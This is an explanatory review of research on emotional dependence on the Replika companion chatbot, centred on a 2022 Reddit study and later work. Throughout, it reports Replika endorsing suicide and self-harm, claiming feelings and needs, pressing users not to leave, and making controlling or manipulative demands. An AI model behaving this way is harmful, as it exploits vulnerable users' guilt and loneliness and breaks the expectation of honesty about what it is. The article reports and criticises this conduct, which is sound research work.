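# Laestadius and colleagues' study of emotional dependence on Replika

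## Replika and how the Reddit posts were studied

Replika is a companion chatbot that its maker, the San Francisco company Luka, markets as a friend, partner or confidant. In December 2022, Laestadius, Bishop and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee published *Too human and not human enough*, an analysis of 582 posts about mental health from r/Replika, the public Reddit forum for the app's users. They asked how using Replika affects mental health and whether it carries risks. They found that some users valued the app's support and some were harmed by emotional dependence, an excessive and dysfunctional attachment that continues even though the person finds it distressing or harmful. Psychologists had developed that concept for human couples. The researchers argued that it fitted these users better than technology dependence, the usual label for compulsive use of social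 media, because the users tried to meet needs they believed Replika had.

### The app between 2017 and 2021

Luka launched Replika in 2017, before large language models could hold a conversation. In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, recalled testing a simple chatbot, built for a bank, in small Russian towns. A woman who worked in a glass factory cried and told Kuyda that no one else talked to her that way. Kuyda concluded that such a product depended more on "human vulnerabilities" than on the quality of the software.

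The notes to the same interview describe the early product as 90% scripts and retrieval models, meaning that the program picked most of its replies from existing text. In 2020 the company joined the test phase of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, and later replaced OpenAI's service with its own model, according to Denis Fedorenko of Replika in the Russian-language talk *How We Gave Up the OpenAI API*. Users could vote each message up or down, and the app favoured the kinds of reply that had earned upvotes. Replika's team later acknowledged in a company blog post that a model that learns from upvotes can come to favour likable replies over accurate ones. These early systems were all far weaker than what chatbots run on now. The current app combines several large language models, some of them from other companies, with scripted dialogue, according to Replika's help page.

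A new user gave the chatbot a name, a gender, a face and a voice. In the App Store, Luka described Replika as a friend without judgment or drama, invited people with depression or anxiety to confide in it, and assured them that it "genuinely cares about you". The app offered coaching for grief and difficult emotions alongside flirting and role-play. It ranked among the top 30 in the store's Health & Fitness category. In 2022, members of the Milwaukee team received Instagram advertisements for Replika. One showed a Replika texting its user a selfie and a message that it would dream about them.

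Replika had a paid tier called Pro. By the time of the study, free users could have Replika only as a "friend" and had to pay to make it a "romantic partner" or "mentor". Users reported that Luka moved many free features into Pro in late 2020. The company had more than 10 million registered users by then or soon after.

Earlier research on human-computer interaction suggested why people might respond socially to such a program. Clifford Nass and his co-workers had found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the computers are machines, a finding known as "computers as social actors". Monti (2026) notes in a discussion of Replika that the effect does not depend on a conscious belief that the technology is human. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, spoke of it in personal terms even though its makers had chosen the name to stress that it was a robot.

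It is still unclear from this finding how far the resemblance goes. Researchers who use theories of human relationships to make predictions about chatbots have had mixed results. For example, people who talked with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, did not become friends with it. They found it predictable and felt they shared no history with it. Laestadius and colleagues therefore asked under what social and technical conditions a relationship with a chatbot comes to resemble a relationship with a person, particularly a bad one.

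### What earlier studies had found

Three earlier studies of Replika had been mostly favourable. Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020), in *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, started with 4,434 reviews from the Google Play store and kept the 1,854 that mentioned social support. Of these, 77% mentioned companionship and 45% mentioned emotional support such as affection or encouragement. One hundred reviews, or 5.4%, described a bad experience, but this is very weak evidence of how common bad experiences were, because the filter would have excluded reviews that contained only complaints. In a second study, the same group asked 66 users what they liked about Replika and whether it had affected them. Twenty-three said it had not or were unsure.

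In the reviews, some users complained that Replika was disturbingly lifelike, while others, put off by nonsensical messages, felt that it was "not human enough". The title of the 2022 paper uses the same contrast with a different meaning, where "too human" refers to a chatbot that seems demanding and emotional, and "not human enough" to one that responds badly to a person in crisis and that a company can change at will.

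For *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who had already formed a friendship with Replika. These users found the relationship rewarding and thought it had improved their wellbeing, though they also reported feeling stigma. One interviewee said they could "never bring myself to delete it", according to *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, an article from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Marita Skjuve worked. Skjuve said in the article that users' dependence on the company was among the most worrying aspects. Replika was about to go behind a paywall, and she expected some people to feel that they had been lured into a relationship and then charged for it.

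Xie and Pentina gave the most direct warning in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, published in January 2022. They analysed 14 interviews, mostly with people they had contacted through r/Replika, using attachment theory, which John Bowlby developed to explain why a frightened child seeks out a caregiver. Nine of the 14 interviewees reported some degree of attachment to the chatbot. One showed signs of addiction and admitted that the hours he spent with it had harmed the rest of his life. Xie and Pentina called their work a pilot and asked for research on the harms.

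The Milwaukee group may have found so much more distress than earlier studies because the product had changed. Ta's survey and Skjuve's interviews both date from spring 2019, before Pro existed and before Luka made the app more immersive and more focused on mental health. The difference may also come from selection, since Ta's group filtered for support, Skjuve's for friendship, and the new study for mental-health vocabulary. Both probably played a part, but the four papers don't provide a way to separate their effects.

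### From a keyword search to a theory

The team included Linnea Laestadius, a public health policy researcher trained in qualitative methods, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a sociologist who had written on what makes people feel they are in the presence of another. The other three authors were students. Andrea Bishop was an undergraduate in political science, Michael Gonzalez was a doctoral student in environmental health, and Diana Illenčík was about to begin a doctorate in sociology.

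On 14 April 2021, Laestadius and colleagues searched an archive of nearly everything published on Reddit for posts in r/Replika that contained at least one term from a long list. The list covered general terms such as "therapist" and "mental illness", words for loneliness, the names of conditions from depression to schizophrenia, and terms for suicide and self-injury, including the altered spellings people use to get past moderation. It contained no words for addiction or attachment, which counts in the paper's favour because the researchers did not find dependence by searching for it.

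The search returned 742 posts. Three were duplicates and users had deleted the content of another three, which left 736. The team read these and excluded 154 that were unrelated to mental health. Search terms such as "alone", "cutting" and "od" are bound to return many unrelated posts. The remaining 582 posts came from 500 usernames and ran from June 2017 to April 2021. Where a post consisted of an image, often a screenshot of a chat, the researchers also looked for a comment in which the poster explained it.

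The researchers analysed the posts using grounded theory, a qualitative method that builds an explanation from coded data instead of testing a hypothesis. A code is a short label for what is happening in a piece of text. Laestadius and Bishop began with open coding, labelling 90 posts incident by incident. They then developed these first labels into more general ones, called focused codes. Bishop applied the focused codes to every post, comparing new posts with earlier ones as she went, and the list grew to more than 70.

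One post can illustrate the steps. A man stopped using Replika for a while because he felt that it had cheated on him, then wrote that he missed his "virtual girlfriend" and was lonely and sad. A first-pass label might be "feeling lonely during a break from the app". The matching focused code would be "Missing Replika", one of two that the paper names, along with "Replika making threats". The researchers would then compare this post with others in which people kept using the app, or longed to, although it upset them. Such posts share a wish to continue despite distress, which the category of emotional dependence expresses. The man's story and the final category come from the paper, but it does not report which post received which code, so the labels in this example are a reconstruction.

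In weekly meetings, the team settled on emotional dependence as the core category, the one that connects the others. Before each meeting, Laestadius and Gonzalez independently coded 20 of the posts Bishop had already coded, and the three discussed differences until they agreed. This is ordinary practice in grounded theory, but it means that most of the coding reflects one student's reading, and the paper gives no statistic for how often the coders agreed before discussion. Outsiders would also find the coding hard to check, because the team paraphrased the posts and quoted only fragments to stop anyone from tracing them through a search engine.

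### Reading the counts

Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some posts in both groups. These counts come from Reddit posts rather than a survey of users, so they don't measure what share of users Replika hurts or helps.

The two groups contain at most 362 of the 582 posts, and fewer if they overlap, so at least 220 posts belong to neither. The 218 posts with a negative experience make up 37% of the sample, but not all of them show emotional dependence. Laestadius and colleagues don't report how many posts in the sample do, although emotional dependence is the paper's central concept.

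The sample depended on who chose to post and on the search terms. A post about suicide or panic attacks would almost certainly appear, whereas one about chatting happily with Replika could not if it used none of the terms. The forum had 36,800 members in late 2021, less than 0.4% of 10 million registered users, and the 500 usernames in the sample amount to little more than 1% of the forum. People who join a forum about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, and people write when something has happened. The researchers saw distraught posts increase after each major software update, so the ratio of bad experiences to good ones partly reflects Luka's release schedule. They caution that stories on the forum may differ from those of the average user.

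This does little to weaken the claim that the pattern exists, since a few clear cases are enough to show that and the posts contain them. The posts also record in detail how people explained their own behaviour, which grounded theory is well suited to studying. Estimating the rate of harm would require a sample drawn from all Replika users.

Cause and sequence are even harder to establish, because most posts are single snapshots. The authors say this kept them from working out a model of how dependence develops over time. If a depressed person uses Replika for hours a day and feels worse, the app may have deepened the depression, the depression may have driven the use, or something else, such as a lockdown, may have driven both. We can't tell which from one post. Lonely users mostly wrote that they had been lonely before they found Replika, but that is their own recollection. Following the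 same people over time would help. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022) interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks and found that the relationships formed gradually and in widely varying ways. The Milwaukee paper's references to "drivers" of dependence, and its statement that dependence "facilitates" harm, are interpretations of what users wrote, and a study with a different design would have to test them.

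*New Media & Society* published the article online in December 2022, about three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and in print in October 2024 (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2024). By then the newest post in the study was three and a half years old.

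## How users came to depend on Replika and to feel it needed them

Laestadius and colleagues traced emotional dependence on Replika to three conditions that work together. Users had unmet needs for support, Replika met those needs at least partly, and its messages gave the impression of a sentient companion that needed the user in return. They stressed the combination because many people use the app without coming to harm.

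### Needs, support and the appearance of a mind

People on r/Replika often wrote that they had turned to the app because of a mental health condition or isolation. From early 2020, some cited the pandemic. Some had nobody else. One user felt so alone that "hugging" Replika made them feel appreciated and loved. Others wanted a romantic partner, either because human partners had disappointed them or because they had never had one.

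Lonely users mostly recalled being lonely before they found Replika, so their posts give little support to an older worry that chatbots pull people away from human company. The app could still have deepened their loneliness afterwards. Dong and colleagues pooled 21 papers and found effects in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. In the Reddit posts, some users thought Replika had improved their social skills with people, while others worried about what would happen to their relationship with Replika if they met someone.

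Several users who had been suicidal also wrote that talking to Replika had helped them a great deal, and one called it a "lifeline". Replika's company helped them, and few credited the mental health tools that Luka had built into the app. One user role-played hiking and having dinner with Replika and felt valued in an otherwise "miserable" life. Another, who was depressed and lonely, became so attached that they paid for Pro to have a "support system". These users would probably have left quickly if the app had given them no comfort.

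The third condition came from Replika's messages about itself, which included stories about its family, past relationships and health. It sometimes described itself as "real" and "alive", and when users asked whether it was sentient, it could reply "I might be". Users often reported that it said it had felt lonely and missed them while they were away. Laestadius and colleagues thought such messages increased use because people enjoyed feeling needed and feared hurting Replika by staying away.

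A survey of people who use conversational AI gives this some support. People who worried more about rejection in human relationships reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they tended to see AI as humanlike, according to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* says the researchers measured that tendency with statements such as "I think AI is alive". The survey can't show whether the tendency came before the problematic use, since people who already depend heavily on a chatbot may come to see it as alive.

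### Role-taking

Psychologists who study couples have found that an emotionally dependent person puts the partner's needs above their own and wants to be the centre of the partner's attention. The dependent person takes the partner's point of view when deciding what to do, which is called role-taking. Laestadius and colleagues found users doing the same with Replika.

The clearest case in Laestadius and colleagues' study is a user who worried about becoming "addicted" to Replika. In the same post, the user felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting. Someone who can't stop watching videos may wish they watched fewer. This user had a similar worry about Replika but also believed they owed it more time.

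Some users also felt conflicted about deleting the app. One told Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt. Another wondered whether deletion was unethical, because they thought Replika could feel love and loneliness.

Some of these users may have believed that Replika was conscious, and several forgot that it wasn't human. Others knew it was an AI and still felt bound to it. One wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them "really" loved each other. People's tendency to treat computers as social actors explains some of this. But feeling guilty for neglecting a machine goes further than being polite to it, and Laestadius and colleagues attribute that guilt partly to Luka, whose app expressed needs and was ambiguous about its sentience. They note that people who try to meet these needs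 feel real distress, even though Replika has no needs.

The paper gives no count of posts with role-taking, just as it gives none for emotional dependence.

### How this differs from depending on a technology

Emotional dependence and technology dependence both involve carrying on with something even though it harms you, as when someone loses sleep to social media every night and can't cut down. Earlier research had found that the two tend to occur together, which may mean that they have similar causes.

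Dependence on Replika differs from other technology dependence in that it involves role-taking, in which users weigh the interests of the technology itself. Established measures of technology dependence did not cover role-taking, so researchers using them could hardly have found it. This weakens the contrast, though it is hard to think what needs someone would attribute to a video feed. Newer scales for "AI dependence" don't settle the matter either. *A scoping review* reports that researchers adapted some of them from scales for smartphone, internet or social media addiction. Others focus on symptoms such as craving and withdrawal, or on the strength of the emotional bond.

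The kind of help that would work depends on why someone opens the app. A daily time limit may be enough if they open it out of habit, but it could make them feel guiltier if they believe someone is waiting for them. Laestadius and colleagues therefore suggested that treatment should resemble help for people in harmful relationships. It would consider the support the person gets from the chatbot and take into account that the chatbot may discourage them from leaving. They did not test this proposal.

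### Dependence when there is nobody else

Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026), two of whom worked on the 2022 paper, concede in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* that the Reddit data limited what the earlier paper could show about the causes of emotional dependence. They write that research had mostly described such dependence and done little to explain it. They propose explaining it with power-dependence theory, which sociologists developed to study relations between people. In this theory, the fewer other sources a person has for a resource such as companionship, the more they depend on whoever provides it, and this dependence gives the provider power over them. In their example, friend A wants company at a concert, and friend B, who would rather stay at home, is more likely to go if B has few other friends.

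Suppose two Replika users want someone to talk to at night. The theory is only that dependence falls as alternatives increase, but for illustration, let dependence equal one divided by the number of sources of company. Maria has Replika and three friends she can call, so her dependence on Replika is 1/4. Tom has only Replika, so his is 1. At midnight, both get a message that Replika is lonely and wants them to stay. Maria would lose little by closing the app, but Tom would be upsetting what he sees as his only company. If Tom then makes two friends, his dependence falls to 1/3, even though the app hasn't changed.

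This gives researchers a way to measure the first of the 2022 conditions, and it fits the users who valued Replika's support more because they had no one else. In the 2022 paper, role-taking underlies dependence. Campos-Castillo and colleagues add that people at a power disadvantage may be more inclined to take the other party's perspective. If so, dependence would also produce role-taking. Researchers would need to follow users from their first weeks to tell the two effects apart.

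The theory doesn't establish when dependence becomes harmful. Someone with no friends who chats happily with Replika every evening is highly dependent by this definition and may be better off for it. Campos-Castillo and colleagues accept this and treat dependence as a continuum. They call users "emotionally dependent" once they find it hard to stop despite harm, but don't know how few alternatives usually lead a user to that point. The number of friends may also be a poor guide, because a person can have many friends but none they would tell about suicidal thoughts. So far the theory is a reinterpretation of what earlier users reported, and it still needs to be tested.

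### What happens when a chatbot asks the user to stay

The claim that needy messages keep people using an app is easier to test. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested it in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* by studying what happens when a user says goodbye. They first had a language model pose as the user in six companion apps, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then say farewell, 200 times in each app. Across five of the apps, including Replika, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional pressure. For Replika alone, the figure was 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker designed for wellbeing and runs as a public benefit corporation, never used emotional pressure. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, similar to what the Reddit users had described.

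The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a chatbot built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye message. Jessie replied with one of six randomly chosen messages, and the person could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The table gives the averages for three of the six messages.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
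|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| An offer to say "one more thing" before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five manipulative messages prolonged the conversation. The plea had the smallest effect, adding less than half a minute. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" applies only to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" hook, which worked by making them curious.

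The reasons people stayed give less support to the 2022 account. The researchers asked participants how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt, and guilt did not explain the extra time or messages in any group. Anger explained some of the additional messages, since people wrote back to object. The researchers also read 50 of the conversations that continued after the plea. The person pushed back in about a fifth of them and was polite in just over half. After repeated appeals, one participant assured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." That resembles role-taking, although ordinary politeness would produce the same reply.

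Some Replika users found the plea binding, but in a separate experiment, people who only read it were much more inclined to quit such an app than people who read a neutral goodbye (70 versus 46 on a 100-point scale).

Guilt may still play a part in long relationships. De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt after a single short chat, because people usually feel it towards someone they are close to. They found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but they tested only the curiosity hook, and ten more minutes is too little time to form a relationship. The experiments show that emotional appeals at parting can delay people who have no bond with the chatbot. The 2022 paper raises the question of whether such appeals work through guilt on people who have had a Replika for a year, and answering it would take an experiment with existing users.

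### How often it appears in real conversations

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied users' conversations with chatbots rather than what users chose to report on Reddit. They analysed 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing those that consisted only of role-played stories. Three to five people coded each transcript for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance.

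At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts, or 63%. "Emotional dependence" appeared in 16, which is 14% of all the transcripts and 22% of the 72. The researchers report the 22% figure. Their label is much broader than the 2022 concept because it covers turning to the AI for comfort or emotional support, which people can do without distress. The coders also recorded dependency as a harm in six transcripts and a compulsive return to the chatbot in one. Both results are closer to what Laestadius and colleagues meant.

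None of the study's 14 labels covers concern for the AI's needs, so it gives no rate for role-taking. But in 58 transcripts, about half, users treated the chatbot as a genuine companion with experiences of its own, which role-taking seems to require. One offered to listen to its stories about life as a spy. At least one user also showed concern for the chatbot's needs. She treated a chatbot called Alaric as her romantic partner, and told it that she felt guilty for not making enough time for it and that it hurt her to see it "stuck" when there was so much it wanted to do. The person who pictured Replika waiting by her phone had written much the same at least two years earlier, about a far simpler system.

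These figures probably understate what happens in long relationships, because half of the donors whose files had usable timestamps had chat histories that spanned only a few hours. Overreliance was also very uneven, with five transcripts containing 61% of the messages the coders marked. People who donate their chats may differ from other users, and it's hard to guess in which direction.

### Is it attachment or addiction?

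The main objection to this line of research is that psychologists have used clinical words too freely. Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their co-authors argued this in a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan reported on in December 2026. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

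The review's standards for attachment and problematic use are strict. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite conflict and real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't meet either standard by itself. The authors don't present their 12 studies as a complete set, and they had to recheck their sources because the records of the original literature search were lost.

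Other researchers disagree with each half of the conclusion. Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell experiments, argues that attachment theory is the right framework for AI companions, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. In one study the article cites, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. Impram and Szabo, however, require more than closeness. *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems* (2026) also disputes the term "attachment" and offers explanations from learning and cognition for behaviour that looks like it.

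Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, take the opposite view on addiction to the review. They compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse, and found three patterns: immersion in role-play, emotional attachment and endless question-asking. But according to Neuroscience News, they had selected posts whose writers already called themselves addicted or feared that they were. The posts are therefore useful for learning what people mean by "addiction", but much less useful for deciding whether it's the right word.

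The review's criticism applies less to the 2022 paper than the paper's vocabulary suggests. Laestadius and colleagues did not diagnose addiction. The word comes from a user, and they argued that the usual model of compulsive technology use missed something. The criticism has some force against their definition of emotional dependence as excessive "attachment". In the posts they studied, some users turned to Replika in a crisis, and some missed it badly when they stopped using it. There is much less evidence that Replika served as a secure base, apart from users who felt more at ease with other people. These were different users in different posts, so the paper does not show that any one user met all four conditions for attachment. The team also judged attachment to be "excessive" from what users wrote, without a clinical assessment.

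Replacing "attachment" with "bond" keeps most of the concept. Some users kept using Replika, or wanted to, although it distressed them, and some did so partly for Replika's sake. Neither of the review's tests covers this second point, because both concern what a person gets from the other party or can't give up. A user who feels guilty about a chatbot that seems lonely is trying to look after it. The title of De Freitas's paper, "AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets", lists caregiving separately from attachment, and caregiving may better describe what these users were doing.

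## Three ways dependence led to harm

Laestadius and colleagues identified three sources of the harm users described: Replika's replies to people in crisis, its own displays of distress, and Luka's changes to the app. Dependent users found it harder than casual users to close the app and forget about these problems, because they had come to rely on Replika for comfort.

### Bad replies to people in crisis

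People regularly told Replika about their mental health and often felt better for it. But Replika also called one user in crisis "boring" and changed the subject while another was explaining their worries. Some users posted screenshots in which it encouraged suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or violence. One asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, and Replika answered, "it would, yes."

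Some people found these exchanges funny. But one user close to self-harm wrote that they "needed" Replika to help because they had no "real people" to talk to, and that its replies were making things worse. Dependence didn't cause the bad replies, but it meant that this person had nowhere else to go for help after receiving them.

The evidence of dependence is weaker in another case. A user's Replika alternated between affection and threats, such as saying it could steal their soul, and then said it no longer loved them and was talking to other people. The researchers inferred that the user was dependent partly because the user had mentioned looking for a girlfriend, but many people looking for a girlfriend are not dependent on a chatbot.

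Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, looked for harmful behaviour in a much larger set of posts from r/Replika. They collected 35,390 excerpts, mostly from chat screenshots, that 10,149 users posted between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 of these by hand, and the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the rest. They classed 29.3% of all excerpts as harmful and sorted them into six categories.

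| Category | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression, such as disregard or manipulation | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

Replies that supported or made light of suicide or self-harm appeared in 304 excerpts, less than 1% of the full set. Replies that disregarded the user's feelings were more than four times as common. When one user said that their daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work. Zhang and colleagues distinguished harm that Replika started from harm that it went along with. In many of the crisis exchanges, the user raised the idea of self-harm and Replika endorsed it or failed to object, a role they call "enabler".

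People choose which screenshots to post, so the 29.3% is not the rate of harm in ordinary conversations. Some users gave Replika imaginary weapons to see what it would do, and the false information category includes Replika saying that the French Open is a golf tournament. GPT-4o also seems to have applied the definitions more broadly than the researchers, who found harm in 22.7% of the excerpts they coded themselves. The collection is only partly independent evidence because it covers the whole period of the 2022 study.

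Replika was already sending users who seemed suicidal a link to a prevention hotline in late 2021, according to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* In 2023 the company said on a safety page that it had fine-tuned its models to respond more safely, Scientific American reported. More sensitive detection has drawbacks too, since some users in the 2022 study were upset that Replika treated them as being in crisis when they weren't. One accused it of trying to "gaslight" them into thinking they had anxiety or depression.

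A recent test suggests that the problem has persisted beyond the early models. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play nine vulnerable users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. Each persona exchanged 40 rounds of small talk with Replika and then raised dangerous subjects. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. In one eating-disorder scenario, 62.5% were harmful, though that figure is based on a few dozen replies at most. Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity and care and almost never disapproval, even when disapproval would have helped. The researchers chose the scenarios to provoke failures, and without the same test on the 2021 app, there is no way to tell whether Replika's replies have become safer.

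### Replika's own distress and demands

Users described Replika as "clingy" and "toxic", and some compared it to an abusive partner. Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in their larger set, with 639 excerpts in which Replika was controlling and 365 in which it was manipulative. It advised one user to leave work early to spend more time with it.

Replika also described mental health problems of its own. One Replika said that it was empty inside and didn't understand the point of living, and its user did everything they could to "let her know she is loved". Other Replikas said they wanted to die or acted out self-harm in role-play. Software can't injure itself, but a user who had taken on Replika's point of view could still find the threat frightening.

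Some users believed that Replika mirrored what people told it, so those with depression or anxiety worried that they had passed it on, and blamed themselves. One felt "extreme guilt" for being negative and "raising" a depressed Replika, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. Users were probably right that their messages affected Replika's replies, because a language model continues the conversation it is given, and gloomy messages tend to draw gloomy answers. But they were wrong to think that somebody was suffering as a result.

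A casual user might have stopped at this point, but dependent users wanted Replika to be affectionate again. Ignoring its distress would not achieve that, so they tried to look after it and put its welfare above their own. Laestadius and colleagues compare this with research on couples, in which emotional dependence predicts that people stay with violent partners. The comparison is limited because someone leaving a violent partner may face real danger or lose their home, whereas a Replika user can delete the app in seconds. The researchers think the users' behaviour looks like dependence because nothing outside the relationship was keeping them in it.

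The evidence here is individual stories. Zhang and colleagues counted what Replika wrote but did not measure how guilty people felt. In the farewell experiments, guilt did not explain why people stayed in a short chat. Nobody has measured how often long-term users feel responsible for a chatbot's mood.

### Changes made by the company

Users had shaped their Replika's personality over months of conversation, and they were upset when it changed. After Luka added more scripted therapy exercises, one person who had been lonely before using the app felt that they had lost a "friend" because of them. Another user hadn't heard about a software update and concluded that "even their Replika" hated them. That user learned about the update from other people's posts on the forum.

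The worst disruption came in late 2020, when users reported that Luka had moved many free features into the paid Pro tier. Some defended the company, which needed revenue to keep the app running, but more described serious distress. Several were struggling and could not afford Pro, and some of them mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. One cried themselves to sleep after losing the one friend who would not leave them. Another accused the developers of "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely and depressed people. These users felt that Luka had taken away or damaged someone they knew, whereas a casual user would have lost only some features.

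A later change let researchers study this more closely. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Replikas that had been romantic partners now answered advances with "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

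De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023, using software to classify their emotional tone. The forums received about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the removal, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. The number of posts containing terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

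The number of posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so many people were also reacting as customers who had paid for something and lost it. But when the researchers read 100 of the posts the software had classed as sad, they found that in 60 the writer linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 to losing it altogether. The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so the later posts may come partly from people who previously had no reason to write. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their work cannot establish causation.

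They therefore ran experiments in which people who used AI companions imagined an update. In one, with 320 users, those who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. With an option to restore the old companion, the score was 39 instead of 51. In another experiment, a technical improvement that let the companion love hundreds of other users at once also increased mourning. Participants were predicting how they would react, and may feel differently about a real loss. A perceived change in the companion's identity led to more mourning among paying subscribers than among other users, which is the most relevant result for the 2022 paper. Subscription is a crude measure of dependence, but the result fits the claim that the same update hurts people more when they are more invested.

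*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the published version of the study adds posts about ChatGPT. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the 30 days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which users found colder than the previous model. In the same analysis, the share for Replika rose from 13% to 38%. People can evidently miss an earlier version of a general-purpose assistant too, though the reaction was weaker.

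*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also used grounded theory to study what happens when companies change or close AI companions. It found that people's reactions depended on how human the companion seemed to them, whom they held responsible, and whether the loss seemed final. The last factor helps explain why the option to restore an old Replika reduced mourning.

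Luka had reason to change the app in 2023. Zhang and colleagues found 1,678 excerpts involving sexual misconduct, many of them advances that continued after the user had refused. Some of the users who complained were minors or thought of Replika only as a friend. Removing erotic roleplay protected these users but hurt others who had come to depend on Replika as a romantic partner.

### Which harms better design could remove

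The paper's title covers all three harms. Replika was too human in the demands it made, and not human enough in how it replied to people in crisis and in how the company that owned it could alter it. Human friends also change, but the company could change every Replika at once.

Laestadius and colleagues thought some of this could be fixed. With a better language model, a chatbot could stop telling people to kill themselves, and it doesn't have to act as though it has needs. They were less sure that a company could remove the risk of dependence and keep the benefits, because people valued Replika for resembling a caring person. Mitsuku, the older chatbot that people found predictable, seemed to produce neither the benefits nor the harms.

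### Does using Replika make people worse off?

Single Reddit posts can't show how their writers would have felt without Replika. De Freitas and colleagues raised this objection to the 2022 paper and others, calling such results "purely anecdotal".

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to avoid the problem by following people over time. They identified Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar posting habits and signs of distress beforehand. One comparison group discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, another discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and a third did not post about AI.

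The method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if lonely language rises from 2% to 3% of posts among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in the comparison group, the estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points. The table gives the study's estimates, in percentage points.

| Signs in posts | Against chatbot users | Against voice-assistant users | Against people not posting about AI |
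|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All of these increases are statistically significant, and all are below two percentage points. Among the more welcome changes, Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief than two of the three comparison groups. The researchers read the grief as a possible sign that users were working through difficult emotions. In 18 interviews, some people said they rehearsed hard conversations with a chatbot before having them with a person. One had largely given up on friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me."

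There are several reasons to doubt that Replika caused the increases. The starting point is a person's first post in a Replika forum, not their first use of the app, and they may have started posting because something went wrong in their life. The researchers also found these users through posts from January 2023 onwards, so some of the distress may be a reaction to the removal of erotic role-play. They collected each person's entire Reddit history, and if they kept the Replika forum posts in their analysis, the second year includes posts from forums where people often discuss loneliness, while the first year has none. Yuan and colleagues say their study "cannot establish a true causality". Aalto University's press release, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, nonetheless describes it as one of the first long-term causal examinations of the subject.

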